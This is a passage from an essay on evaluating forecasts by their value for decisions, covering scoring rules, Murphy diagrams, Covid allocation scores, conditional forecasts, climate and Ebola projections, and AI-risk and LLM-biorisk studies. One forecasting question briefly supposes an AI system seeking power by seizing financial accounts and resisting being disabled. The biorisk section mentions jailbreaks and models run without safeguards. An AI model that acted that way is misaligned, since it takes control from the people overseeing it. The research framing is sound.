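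Levinstein shows that any choice between two actions fits this scheme if neither action affects the event. In the main example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes Alice 2 units of annoyance, and leaving it at home on a wet day causes her 3 more than carrying it would. The threshold is the annoyance from a false alarm (carrying the umbrella on a dry day) divided by the sum of the two, or 2/(2 + 3), so Alice should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 40%.

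Other proper scores give the crowd's members different weights. The logarithmic score weights each ratio by 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 4 at a ratio of 60%, 6 at 20% and 101 at 1%. It therefore gives more weight to people who can protect themselves cheaply, and B helps those people most. B's average logarithmic score is 0.277 and A's is 0.325, so the ranking of the two forecasters reverses.

The weights that the Brier and logarithmic scores give to differences in probability may not match anyone's real decisions. Levinstein considers the chance that his own house will burn down within a year. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal because it affects how much insurance he would buy, but he would act the same way whether the chance was one in a million or one in ten million. The Brier score gives too little weight to the first difference, and the logarithmic score gives too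 much to the second.

The Brier score thus already measures decision value, but it averages over a mix of decision-makers that may not match any real group. Half of its weight goes to people for whom protection costs more than half of the loss it could prevent. That weighting is odd for judging warnings of catastrophe, where even expensive precautions usually cost a small fraction of the possible loss.

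### Comparing forecasters for every user at once

If users have different cost–loss ratios, an evaluator can show the results for all of them. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) recommends a graph called a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist, who drew similar ones in the 1970s. The horizontal axis gives the ratio from 0 to 1, and the height of a forecaster's curve is the average regret of a user with that ratio. The area under the curve is half the forecaster's Brier score.

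If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, every user does at least as well with the first forecaster, who also scores at least as well under every proper scoring rule. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance. It is easy to check because the curves are straight lines between the probabilities the forecasters stated, so an evaluator needs to compare them only at those probabilities and just below each one.

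The curves for A and B cross. B is better for users with ratios between 1.25% and 45%, while A is better for those between 45% and 85% and for a tiny group between 1% and 1.25%. Everyone else does equally well with either. The Brier scores are so close because the area between the curves where B is better is almost the same as the area where A is better. The corrected version of B dominates A, since its curve is lower from 1.25% to 45% and the same everywhere else.

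Ehm and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of US recessions, using 186 quarters of data up to 2014. They compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks a panel of economists, with a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For the current quarter, the economists' curve was lower at every cost–loss ratio, although the difference was statistically clear only at low ratios. The economists did better partly because they could use news from within the quarter, which the model lacked. A business deciding whether to prepare for a recession could choose the survey without first working out its own cost–loss ratio.

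Often neither forecaster dominates. When Ehm and colleagues compared the same survey's inflation forecasts with those from a survey of consumers, the curves crossed, and the differences were too uncertain to favour either. A Murphy diagram still shows which users should prefer which forecaster. This is especially useful for a national weather service, which has very many users and can't know what a storm would cost each of them.

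### Forecasts for traders and hospitals

Economists have long had evidence that more accurate forecasts are not always more valuable in practice. In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) asked why profit-seeking firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well by standard measures of average error. When they measured forecasts by the profits the forecasts could bring, they found only a very weak relationship between profit and average error.

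A less accurate forecast can lead to a better decision. Suppose an interest rate falls from 5% to 4.9%. One forecaster predicted 5.1%, an error of 0.2 points, and another predicted 4%, an error of 0.9. Bond prices rise when interest rates fall, so an investor who believed the second forecaster bought bonds and made money, while one who believed the first sold them and missed the gain. For this decision, predicting whether the rate would rise or fall matters more than predicting a number close to the actual rate.

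But profit is a narrow measure of value. Much of what a trader gains from a good forecast may come from the person on the other side of the trade, so a forecast can be very valuable to the trader and do little for everyone else.

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts of Covid-19 hospital admissions by how well they would have helped an official divide scarce supplies among the American states. The hypothetical official had 15,000 units of some resource, such as hospital beds, to distribute two weeks before the patients arrived.

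The method first finds the division of units among states that would leave the least unmet need if the forecast were right. In this division, every state has the same forecast probability of running short, because otherwise moving a unit to a state more likely to run short would be expected to help. Once the actual admissions are known, the evaluators count the patients who would have gone without under this division and subtract the number who would have gone without even with a perfect forecast. The remainder is the allocation score, and zero is best.

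In the paper's small example, the forecast need is 1 unit in one place and 4 in another. The official has 10 units and sends 2 to the first place and 8 to the second. The actual needs are 1 and 10, so the first place has a spare unit and the second is short by 2. Perfect foresight would still have left a shortage of 1, because total need was 11. The allocation score is the difference between the two shortages, which is 1. Doubling both forecasts would have led to the same division and the same score, because only the relative needs matter for this decision.

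Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts from the winter of 2021–22, when the Omicron variant was spreading. The table gives some of the results for 3 January 2022, when 19,581 people entered hospital nationally. The last column shows the weighted interval score, an accuracy measure that penalises forecasters for wide ranges and for outcomes that fall outside them. Lower scores are better in both columns.

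| Method | Avoidable unmet need | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select model | 669 | 133 |
| Division by population, with no forecast | 865 | – |
| Combined forecast of many models | 873 | 159 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha model | 995 | 91 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky model | 1,358 | 102 |

The JHUAPL-Bucky model was the second most accurate of the ten that made forecasts for that day, but it had the third-worst allocation score. Following its forecasts would have meant sending too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select had the best allocation score even though its forecasts were generally too low, because they better reflected which states would need more than others.

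Over 13 weeks the two measures agreed much more closely. The same four models took the top four places on both, in a different order. Accuracy was thus a reasonable guide to a model's usefulness over the whole winter, but a poor one in some individual weeks. The allocation score also showed, as accuracy alone would not have, that no individual model did better than dividing supplies by population, including the model that was most accurate on average. Avoidable unmet need averaged 464 patients under the population rule and 389 with the combined forecast.

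These results come from an imaginary decision, and the forecasters didn't know they would be scored this way. If they had known, they might have put more effort into the differences between states.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Value can also help people decide what to forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for short-run questions whose answers would reveal the most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters, asking each for a probability of extinction and then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events that shows how much each would raise or lower the probability of extinction.

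The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with definite answers. One was whether, by 2050, developers would have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI system that had been seeking power through actions such as taking control of financial accounts. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the probability of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

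McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by what they call value of information. They used a standard statistical formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to measure how much each possible answer would change a person's belief about the final question, and weighted each change by the probability of that answer. The result is the improvement the person expects in their logarithmic score on the final question. They then divided it by the largest possible improvement, which would come from learning the final answer.

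For example, suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 1%. That estimate would rise to 3% if a certain event happened, which has a 10% chance, and fall to about 0.8% if it didn't. Although the event would triple the estimate, finding out whether it happens would resolve only about 3% of the person's uncertainty on average, because it probably won't happen and the estimate would then change little.

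The best question in the study, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.3% on this measure. The researchers also scored ten of the most popular AI questions on existing forecasting websites. The best of these, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

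The comparison favours the new questions somewhat, since the websites' questions weren't meant to give clues about extinction. It also relies on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds, and they made some of those guesses in a minute or less. The specialists in the study found questions about whether AI systems were properly aligned more informative than the superforecasters did, so the ranking depends on who is asked. Anyone can now forecast ten questions from the project in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that runs until 2100.

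A more basic limitation is that the measure tracks changes in belief rather than savings. In the 1% example, the answer can change a decision only for someone whose threshold for acting lies between about 0.8% and 3%, so the question is worth nothing to an official who would act at 5%. For an official who would act at 2%, it is worth one-thousandth of the possible loss, because there is a 10% chance of learning that the risk is 3%, one percentage point above the threshold.

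By Schervish's theorem, an expected gain in logarithmic score is an average over people with every possible threshold for acting, so it can be positive even if a particular official gains nothing. Different scores can also favour different questions. Levinstein imagines a fan who gives her team a 50% chance of having won. She can either find out who was pitching, which would move her estimate to 75% or 25%, or take a 20% chance of learning the result for certain. Finding out the pitcher gives her the better expected Brier score, while the chance of learning the result gives her the better expected logarithmic score. To choose questions for a government, one would need to know which decisions it faces and at what probability each would change.

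### Whose losses count

Critics of decision value object that a forecast has no single value, because people's stakes differ. Suppose the residents of the riverside town put the cost of the barriers at 2, while the shopkeepers, who lose trade when the barriers block the waterfront, put the full cost at 6. Over the same 100 periods, B is the better forecaster by the residents' figures, because following B's advice costs 50 and following A's costs 100. By the shopkeepers' figures A is better, because following A's advice costs 100 and following B's costs 130. Companies that would pay for a delay in AI development and members of the public who would bear the risk could disagree about forecasters in the same way. Gerding and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their allocation score, which takes no account of whether the division is fair.

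Supporters of decision value can reply that evaluators don't have to choose the stakes for everyone, because they can publish the whole Murphy diagram and let each group read off the result at its own ratio. If one forecaster does best at every ratio, the groups can agree on whom to consult without agreeing on the stakes. In this example, both would accept the corrected version of B. If the curves cross, the groups at least learn that they disagree about the stakes and not about the evidence.

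This reply works well for choosing a forecaster but less well for choosing a policy. The town has only one set of barriers, so someone has to decide whose costs determine when they go up. Scoring the forecasts can't settle this, whether the scores measure accuracy or value for decisions.

### Values hidden in the score

An evaluator could also choose the stakes to favor one forecast, setting the ratio at 60% to make A win or at 20% to make B win. Accuracy seems safer because measuring it doesn't require anyone to put a value on flood damage.

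But the Brier score includes a choice of stakes too, as Schervish's theorem shows, and most people who use it don't know what they have chosen. It's better to make that choice openly. The danger of manipulation comes mainly from choosing the stakes after the results are in, and organisers can prevent this by announcing the stakes beforehand. Ehm and colleagues recommend that anyone who pays forecasters for their performance disclose the scoring formula, as data-science competitions on Kaggle do.

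Forecasters who know the stakes in advance still have no reason to lie. If they are scored by the cost of the decision their forecast would lead to, they expect the lowest cost when the decision-maker acts on their true beliefs, so the score is always proper. With only one cost–loss ratio, though, it isn't strictly proper. If the ratio is 20%, forecasts of 21% and 99% lead to the same decision and receive the same score, so a forecaster who believes 21% can report 99% without penalty. An evaluator can fix this by giving some weight to every ratio between 0 and 1, which makes the honest forecast the only one with the best expected score.

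### Luck in single decisions

Good decisions can turn out badly. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of an insurer deciding which claims need a specialist's attention. A claim may look routine on all the available evidence and then become expensive for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Evaluators who mark the original decision as wrong are mistaking bad luck for bad judgement.

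The riverside town example shows how misleading a single case can be. A and B lead to different decisions in 20 of the 100 periods. In 11 of them there is no flood, and following A saves the 2 units that the town would have spent on barriers if it had followed B. In the other nine there is a flood, and following A costs 10 units instead of 2. Someone who looked at only one of these 20 periods would therefore probably conclude that A was the better adviser, although following B saves 50 units overall.

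The obvious remedy is to judge forecasters over many decisions, as in the 100 periods, but a ministry facing a possible AI catastrophe has no such record. Where outcomes are a poor guide, Helzner suggests also asking whether the decision-maker combined probabilities and costs consistently. The ministry would pass this test if it bought the safeguard after a forecast of 30% or declined it after a forecast of 2%. The test can show that a decision followed from a forecast, but not that the forecast was good.

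Forecasts are also harder to judge when the precaution prevents the event itself. The town can see the river rise behind its barriers and learn whether they were needed, but the ministry's safeguard may stop the disaster from starting, which would leave the ministry unsure whether it was needed. Methods for measuring decision value mostly assume that this doesn't happen. Levinstein considers only choices that don't affect the event, and Gerding and colleagues leave out vaccines because they would change how many people fall ill.

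The claim that the first forecaster saved the ministry 15 units therefore depends on two assumed numbers, the 30% risk without the safeguard and the 5% risk with it. A real ministry would have to estimate both, and it could observe the outcome of only the choice it made.

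## Forecasting the result of each possible response

The ministry's decision depended on two probabilities, a 30% risk of disaster without the safeguard and a 5% risk with it. Any single probability leaves out at least one of them. Advocates of conditional forecasts want forecasters to state both and be judged on the accuracy of each.

Giving both numbers provides a forecast for either reaction and divides the work sensibly. The forecaster needs to understand only the danger, and the ministry, which knows its own budget and politics better than any outsider, decides what to do. A forecaster who gives one overall probability must also predict the ministry's decision.

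The list can include more than two responses. Suppose the ministry could also pay for inspections, either instead of the safeguard or in addition to it.

| Response | Cost | Risk of disaster | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30% | 30 |
| Inspections | 4 | 15% | 19 |
| Safeguard | 10 | 5% | 15 |
| Both | 14 | 3% | 17 |

The safeguard alone is the best choice. Adding inspections would cost 4 units and save 2 on average. If the price of the safeguard rose to 15, inspections alone would become the best choice. The ministry could work this out from the same four probabilities, without going back to the forecaster.

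### When a conditional forecast stays correct

A conditional forecast isn't automatically safe from the reactions it causes. Boeken and colleagues give the exact condition. Write F for the forecast, A for the response and Y for the outcome. The forecaster has a fixed target if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means that someone announces F. In words, once we know which response people chose, knowing which forecast they heard tells us nothing more about the chance of disaster.

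This holds if the response separates the forecast from the outcome, meaning that the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it names, and nothing left out of the forecast drives both the response and the outcome. Climate projections come close to meeting this condition, since a projection of the temperature under a given level of pollution can affect the temperature only by changing what people emit. Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse result, that if the response doesn't separate the forecast from the outcome, forecasters who know only which things can influence which can't be sure that any correct conditional forecast exists.

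The ministry's forecast could fail in two ways. First, suppose companies become more careful when they hear the 30% figure, even if the ministry buys nothing, and the risk without the safeguard falls from 30% to 22%. Announcing the forecast would then make it wrong. The forecaster can fix this by specifying the companies' behaviour as part of the response.

A hidden common cause is harder to notice. Suppose half of all years are calm, with a 10% risk of disaster if the ministry does nothing, and half are tense, with a 50% risk. The safeguard removes five-sixths of the risk in either kind of year, so the average risk is still 30% without it and 5% with it. But the ministry knows from intelligence reports which kind of year it is, and it buys the safeguard only in tense years. Disasters then happen in 8.3% of the years with the safeguard and 10% of the years without it. These records make the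 safeguard look almost useless, although it cuts the risk by 42 percentage points in the years when the ministry uses it.

If a more alarming forecast persuaded the ministry to buy the safeguard in calm years too, the figure for years with the safeguard would fall from 8.3% to 5%, so the correct conditional probability would again depend on what the forecaster announced.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of a correct forecast that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win. Voters can't learn from this forecast whether electing Democrats would harm the economy. Forecasts about AI can mislead in the same way. A catastrophe might be more likely in futures where governments regulate AI strictly, because governments tend to regulate after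 frightening incidents. A minister who mistook this correlation for an effect of regulation could reject a law that would have helped.

The remedy is to add the common cause to the conditions. In the ministry's case, the forecaster would give four numbers: 10% without the safeguard and 1.7% with it in calm years, and 50% and 8.3% in tense ones. Ten yes-or-no conditions would make 1,024 combinations. Nobody would ask a person for that many forecasts, but Alexander points out that an AI forecaster could produce them for slightly more money. At least one company tries something like this, though no one has studied how well it works. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AI systems have caught up with the best superforecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers who spoke to Alexander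 a year later thought they were still behind on conditional ones.

### Sleepwalk bias

An overall forecast of disaster includes a forecast of what people will do to prevent it, and forecasters may be bad at that part. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that we often imagine people sleepwalking into a disaster they can see coming, and underestimate how hard they will work to avoid it. Schubert's examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, and predictions that the world would run out of resources.

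Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. People also mix up predictions (what they would bet on) and warnings (what they expect if nobody acts).

A handful of disasters that didn't happen can't show how common this bias is. As a reader replied to Schubert, a fair test would need a representative sample of warnings, including those that people ignored, and climate change may be a disaster that is happening despite the warnings. Schubert claims only that the bias gives us some reason to lower our estimates of catastrophic risk, which other reasons may outweigh. He adds that it would be dangerous to relax because of the bias, since an optimistic forecast can also be self-defeating.

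Two people can agree about a danger and still give very different probabilities if they expect different responses to it. Suppose two forecasters both accept that the risk is 30% without the safeguard and 5% with it. One thinks there is a 90% chance that the ministry will buy the safeguard and gives an overall risk of 7.5%. The other thinks the chance is only 10% and gives 27.5%. They could argue about the technology without realizing that they disagree only about what the ministry will do.

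Different assumptions about the response may explain some of the disagreement about AI, but probably not all of it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers estimated that risk, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. People who agreed that the risk was 30% under one response and 5% under the other could not consistently give an overall figure outside that range, whatever they expected the ministry to do. Assumptions about the response could explain the whole spread of answers only if everyone agreed that the right response removes practically all the risk and the wrong one leaves it at 70% or more. Judging by their arguments about AI, researchers disagree about the danger as well.

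### How conditions get lost

Schubert also raises the problem that a conditional warning, such as "There will be a disaster if nobody acts", may not frighten people, because they assume that somebody will act. An unconditional prediction of disaster is more alarming and may do more to prevent it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes climate scientists as facing this problem. If they allow for society's response in their forecasts, they may weaken the worry that is producing the response.

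This gives forecasters a reason to be alarming rather than accurate, which has the same drawback as telling the ministry 100%. It may also be unnecessary, because audiences often ignore the condition anyway. This happened to Imperial College's Report 9 of 16 March 2020, whose figure of 510,000 British deaths assumed no controls. On 25 March, two days after Britain announced its lockdown, the report's lead author, Neil Ferguson, told a parliamentary committee that deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. Some commentators treated this as a retraction, but the two figures were for different policies, and Ferguson replied that the estimate of how deadly the virus was hadn't changed.

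Critics called Imperial's figures too pessimistic, but only the lower figure could be tested directly, and it was too optimistic. Britain passed 20,000 deaths about a month later.

### The risk of an AI-assisted epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) used conditional forecasts to study the risk that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, could help someone start an epidemic. They recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Everyone estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

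One assumption was about the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well people or AI systems can find out what went wrong in a virology experiment. Others were about how many non-experts could make live influenza virus with AI help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers.

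| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the test in early 2026 | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

With the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models under their own control and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders.

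A funder deciding whether to support these safeguards needs the difference between 1.25% and 0.4%, which is 0.85 percentage points. The larger gap between 0.3% and 1.5% shows how much more worried the experts would be if AI did well on a test, which the funder can't control. Mixing the rows by comparing 0.4% with 0.3% would wrongly suggest that safeguards make an epidemic more likely.

Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, reducing its annual probability by 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, if AI gives half of non-experts this ability. A grant that raised the chance of governments and companies adopting the safeguards by two percentage points would prevent about 17 of those deaths. The funder would then have to multiply that number by the probability of the scenario and add the benefits of the safeguards in less extreme ones. This calculation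 requires the 0.85-point estimate, but it also requires an estimate of how much a grant would increase adoption, which the study doesn't provide.

Even the 0.85 needs care, because it is a difference between two medians. An invented panel of three experts shows what can go wrong.

| Expert | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| Second | 1.25% | 1.15% | 0.1 points |
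| Third | 5% | 0.4% | 4.6 points |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

The medians with and without safeguards are the same as in the real study, but the typical expert on this panel thinks the safeguards do very little. A funder should therefore also ask for the median, across experts, of the reduction each one expects from the safeguards.

### What happened when AI passed the test

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare virologists with existing AI systems. They found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025.

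This mistake damages the overall forecast more than the conditional one. To be consistent, someone who gave exactly the median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI did this well by early 2026, must have thought the chance of AI doing so was 20% or less, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once o3 had passed, the 0.3% was out of date, but the 1.5% could replace it without a new survey.

It is less clear whether 1.5% was the right replacement. Someone who imagines AI matching top virologists within a year or so may picture AI that is suddenly good at every part of laboratory work. Passing the test is less alarming if the test was just easier for AI than people expected.

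A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives this doubt some support. They questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some time after August 2025, when o3's result was already several months old. The forecasters' median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% that the earlier panel's answers implied. These were different people, and the event was slightly broader because it also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, these forecasters either didn't know that AI had passed the test or gave it much less weight than the earlier panel had expected to.

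The later survey was meant to predict the results of an experiment by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The novices were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs, including some LLMs without their usual biosecurity safeguards. Only 5.2% of the novices with LLMs and 6.6% of those without them completed all three central tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

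Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The experiment used models from mid-2025 and can't show what later ones would do, so Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if someone repeated it in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.7% if 25% of the novices with LLMs succeeded and 5% of those without did, and 1.3% if half of those with LLMs succeeded.

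These conditions are better chosen than most, because an organisation with a laboratory can find out whether they hold. But like the conditions in many other forecasts about AI, they concern what AI can do rather than what anyone might do about it. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes a dashboard of forecasts by leading AI models. In September 2026, these forecasts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.47%. The estimate was 1.42 times as high when each model assumed unusually fast progress in AI over the following six months. A government could use that figure to decide how closely to watch AI progress, but to choose a policy it would need estimates of the risk under each one. The institute has begun to produce such forecasts, which it calls preliminary.

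### Checking the response that nobody chose

Suppose the ministry buys the safeguard in a hundred similar cases and five disasters follow. That result matches the forecast of 5% with the safeguard but doesn't test the forecast of 30% without it. A forecaster who had said 80% without the safeguard and 5% with it would have the same record.

Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right about every response that might follow its announcement, and counterfactually correct if it is right about every response that certainly won't. The ministry bought the safeguard because of the counterfactual part of the forecast. No outcome can show that part to be wrong, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by misstating it. Researchers in climate science and epidemiology have looked for indirect ways to check counterfactual forecasts, with mixed success.

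#### Climate projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) wanted to test the physics behind 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. Each projection also depended on an assumption about future emissions, so one with correct physics could still miss if people emitted more or less than its creators had assumed.

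They did so without running the old models again. Greenhouse gases and other pollutants change the balance between the energy that the Earth receives and the energy it sends back to space, and scientists call this change forcing. For each projection, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming it gave per unit of forcing and multiplied this by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

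3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

They then made the same calculation from measured temperatures and estimates of the actual forcing. If a projection and the observations gave similar results, the projection's physics was about right, even if its emissions assumptions were wrong.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed change in temperature, and 14 were consistent with the observed warming per unit of forcing. The best-known projection, by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues, featured in testimony to the US Congress in 1988. The scenario they thought most plausible overestimated the later warming by about 54%, which critics have often cited as a failure. But it also overestimated the growth in forcing by 27%, partly because Hansen's group expected more halocarbons, which include the ozone-destroying gases that governments were about to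 restrict. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the scenario overestimated warming per unit of forcing by roughly 21%, which is within the margin of error.

An adjustment like this can also show that an accurate forecast was lucky. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell was among the most accurate on temperature, with a score of 0.91 out of 1, yet it failed the adjusted test. It overestimated the warming per unit of forcing but left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors nearly cancelled. The adjustment did not raise the average score across all 17 projections, which was 0.69 with or without it.

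The method works because warming is roughly proportional to forcing, so we can use evidence about the emissions people produced to learn something about those they avoided. It works less well for emissions very different from the real ones. Hansen's group also ran a scenario in which forcing stopped growing after 2000, and it failed the adjusted test, although two other scenarios from the same model passed. Nobody knows of a comparably simple relationship between safety measures and the risk of an AI catastrophe.

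#### Covid-19 scenarios

Epidemics depend on people's behaviour and on new variants of the virus, so epidemic projections are harder to adjust. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a group of modelling teams, published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, which usually combined two assumptions about one uncertainty, such as high or low vaccine uptake, with two about another, such as how easily a new variant spread.

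Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, judged the models mainly on the scenarios that had come closest to reality. They excluded the weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant, which happened in half of the rounds, after 22 weeks on average. Only 31% of the combinations of scenario and week remained.

In those, the hub's combined projections had errors 39% to 58% smaller than a model that assumed no change, depending on whether the teams were projecting cases, hospital admissions or deaths. But the ranges meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time did so only about 79% of the time. The projections also showed growth in only 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing, a lower share than someone would get by choosing at random between "rising", "flat" and "falling".

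Howerton and colleagues also tested their method. If the models were sound and the method had selected the right scenarios, the projections for those scenarios should have been the most accurate. They were the most accurate in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections based on less realistic assumptions did at least as well, so some of the hub's successes were probably luck, like Mitchell's.

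The differences between scenarios matter most for policy, but Howerton and colleagues say they did not try to test them. US officials used two of the rounds in 2022 when they decided to recommend a new booster vaccine to a wide range of age groups. For that decision, they needed the difference between an epidemic with the boosters and one without them. Howerton and colleagues also had no data to check the scenarios' assumptions about measures such as social distancing. They suggest that modellers could correct the assumptions afterwards and rerun their projections. This would better separate errors in the models from errors in the scenarios, but there would still be no observed epidemic without boosters to compare with the projections.

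#### The Ebola projection

In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 without further intervention or changes in people's behaviour. Allowing for unreported cases raised the figure to 1.4 million, and that number made the headlines. The agency also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by that date if about 70% of patients were soon in treatment centres or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone.

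By that January, the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases. The fair comparison is with the projection of 550,000, which also leaves out unreported cases. Even that projection was almost 30 times too high as a description of what happened, but it is very hard to judge as a conditional forecast because its condition held for at most a few weeks.

Small changes in behaviour make a large difference to a projection of this kind. Over 120 days, an epidemic that doubles every 20 days grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every 30 days grows 16-fold. The projection for no further action assumed that frightened people would go on caring for the sick and burying the dead as before for four months, even as cases multiplied. Winsberg criticised the same convenient assumption in Report 9.

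A donor also can't use the gap between 550,000 and 19,000 to measure what foreign aid achieved, because it includes the effects of everything that governments, aid workers and local communities did. Cases in Liberia began to fall in the autumn, before most of the treatment centres that the United States was building had opened, so people's own precautions probably account for a good part of the difference. The useful projection for a donor would have compared the epidemic with and without the new centres, assuming that people took their own precautions in both cases.

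#### Experiments and games

Active Site's experiment avoided this problem because one group of novices had LLMs and a similar group didn't. Forecasters could therefore be wrong about either group's success rate or about the difference between them.

| | Without LLMs | With LLMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
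| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

An evaluator who saw only the results for novices without LLMs would have found that the typical forecaster was about five percentage points too high, but not that the expected benefit of LLMs didn't appear. The evaluator would also have judged the virologists far less accurate than the superforecasters. Yet the virologists were only slightly less accurate about the difference between novices with and without LLMs, which is what matters for judging the danger from LLMs. A forecaster's accuracy about the result of one response is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy about the effect of choosing it.

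Researchers can't test the effects of regulating AI by randomly assigning some worlds to regulate it and others not to. Alexander describes a substitute that the Forecasting Research Institute is trying, in which AI systems forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, so they can compare the forecasts with the results of every choice. An AI system that did well would have shown that it can distinguish the effects of a decision from the circumstances that led to it. It would still need information the saved games don't contain about how a safety measure affects the risk from advanced AI.

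## Doubts that AI risk probabilities should guide policy

A forecaster who gives the ministry a probability for each response needs a way to estimate it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can reliably estimate such probabilities for AI catastrophes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster could convince a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, calculating from a trusted theory, or showing a good forecasting record. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

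Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can have probabilities, and they don't mind researchers and companies using such estimates, but they object to governments using them. They think a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the release of AI models that anyone can download, owes those people a justification, and that a guess isn't good enough. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they argue, people would ask for evidence before acting.

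### No comparable cases

Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. There is never a single correct class, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate.

Political events are harder to classify, but Tetlock has pointed out that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, resembled failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced currency conversions. People have compared extinction by AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. These comparisons are very little help in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the two questions the risk mainly depends on.

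A reader commenting on the essay argues that the default risk is harder to define for AI than for an asteroid. With an asteroid, the default is that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies already try to make it controllable because customers want products that do what they ask. It is hard to say how much of that work a forecast should leave out if it assumes no new protection. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by comparing the risk with and without one specific measure, as in the study of AI-assisted epidemics, but they still need evidence for both estimates.

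### No tested theory

A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how impact frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often much larger ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.
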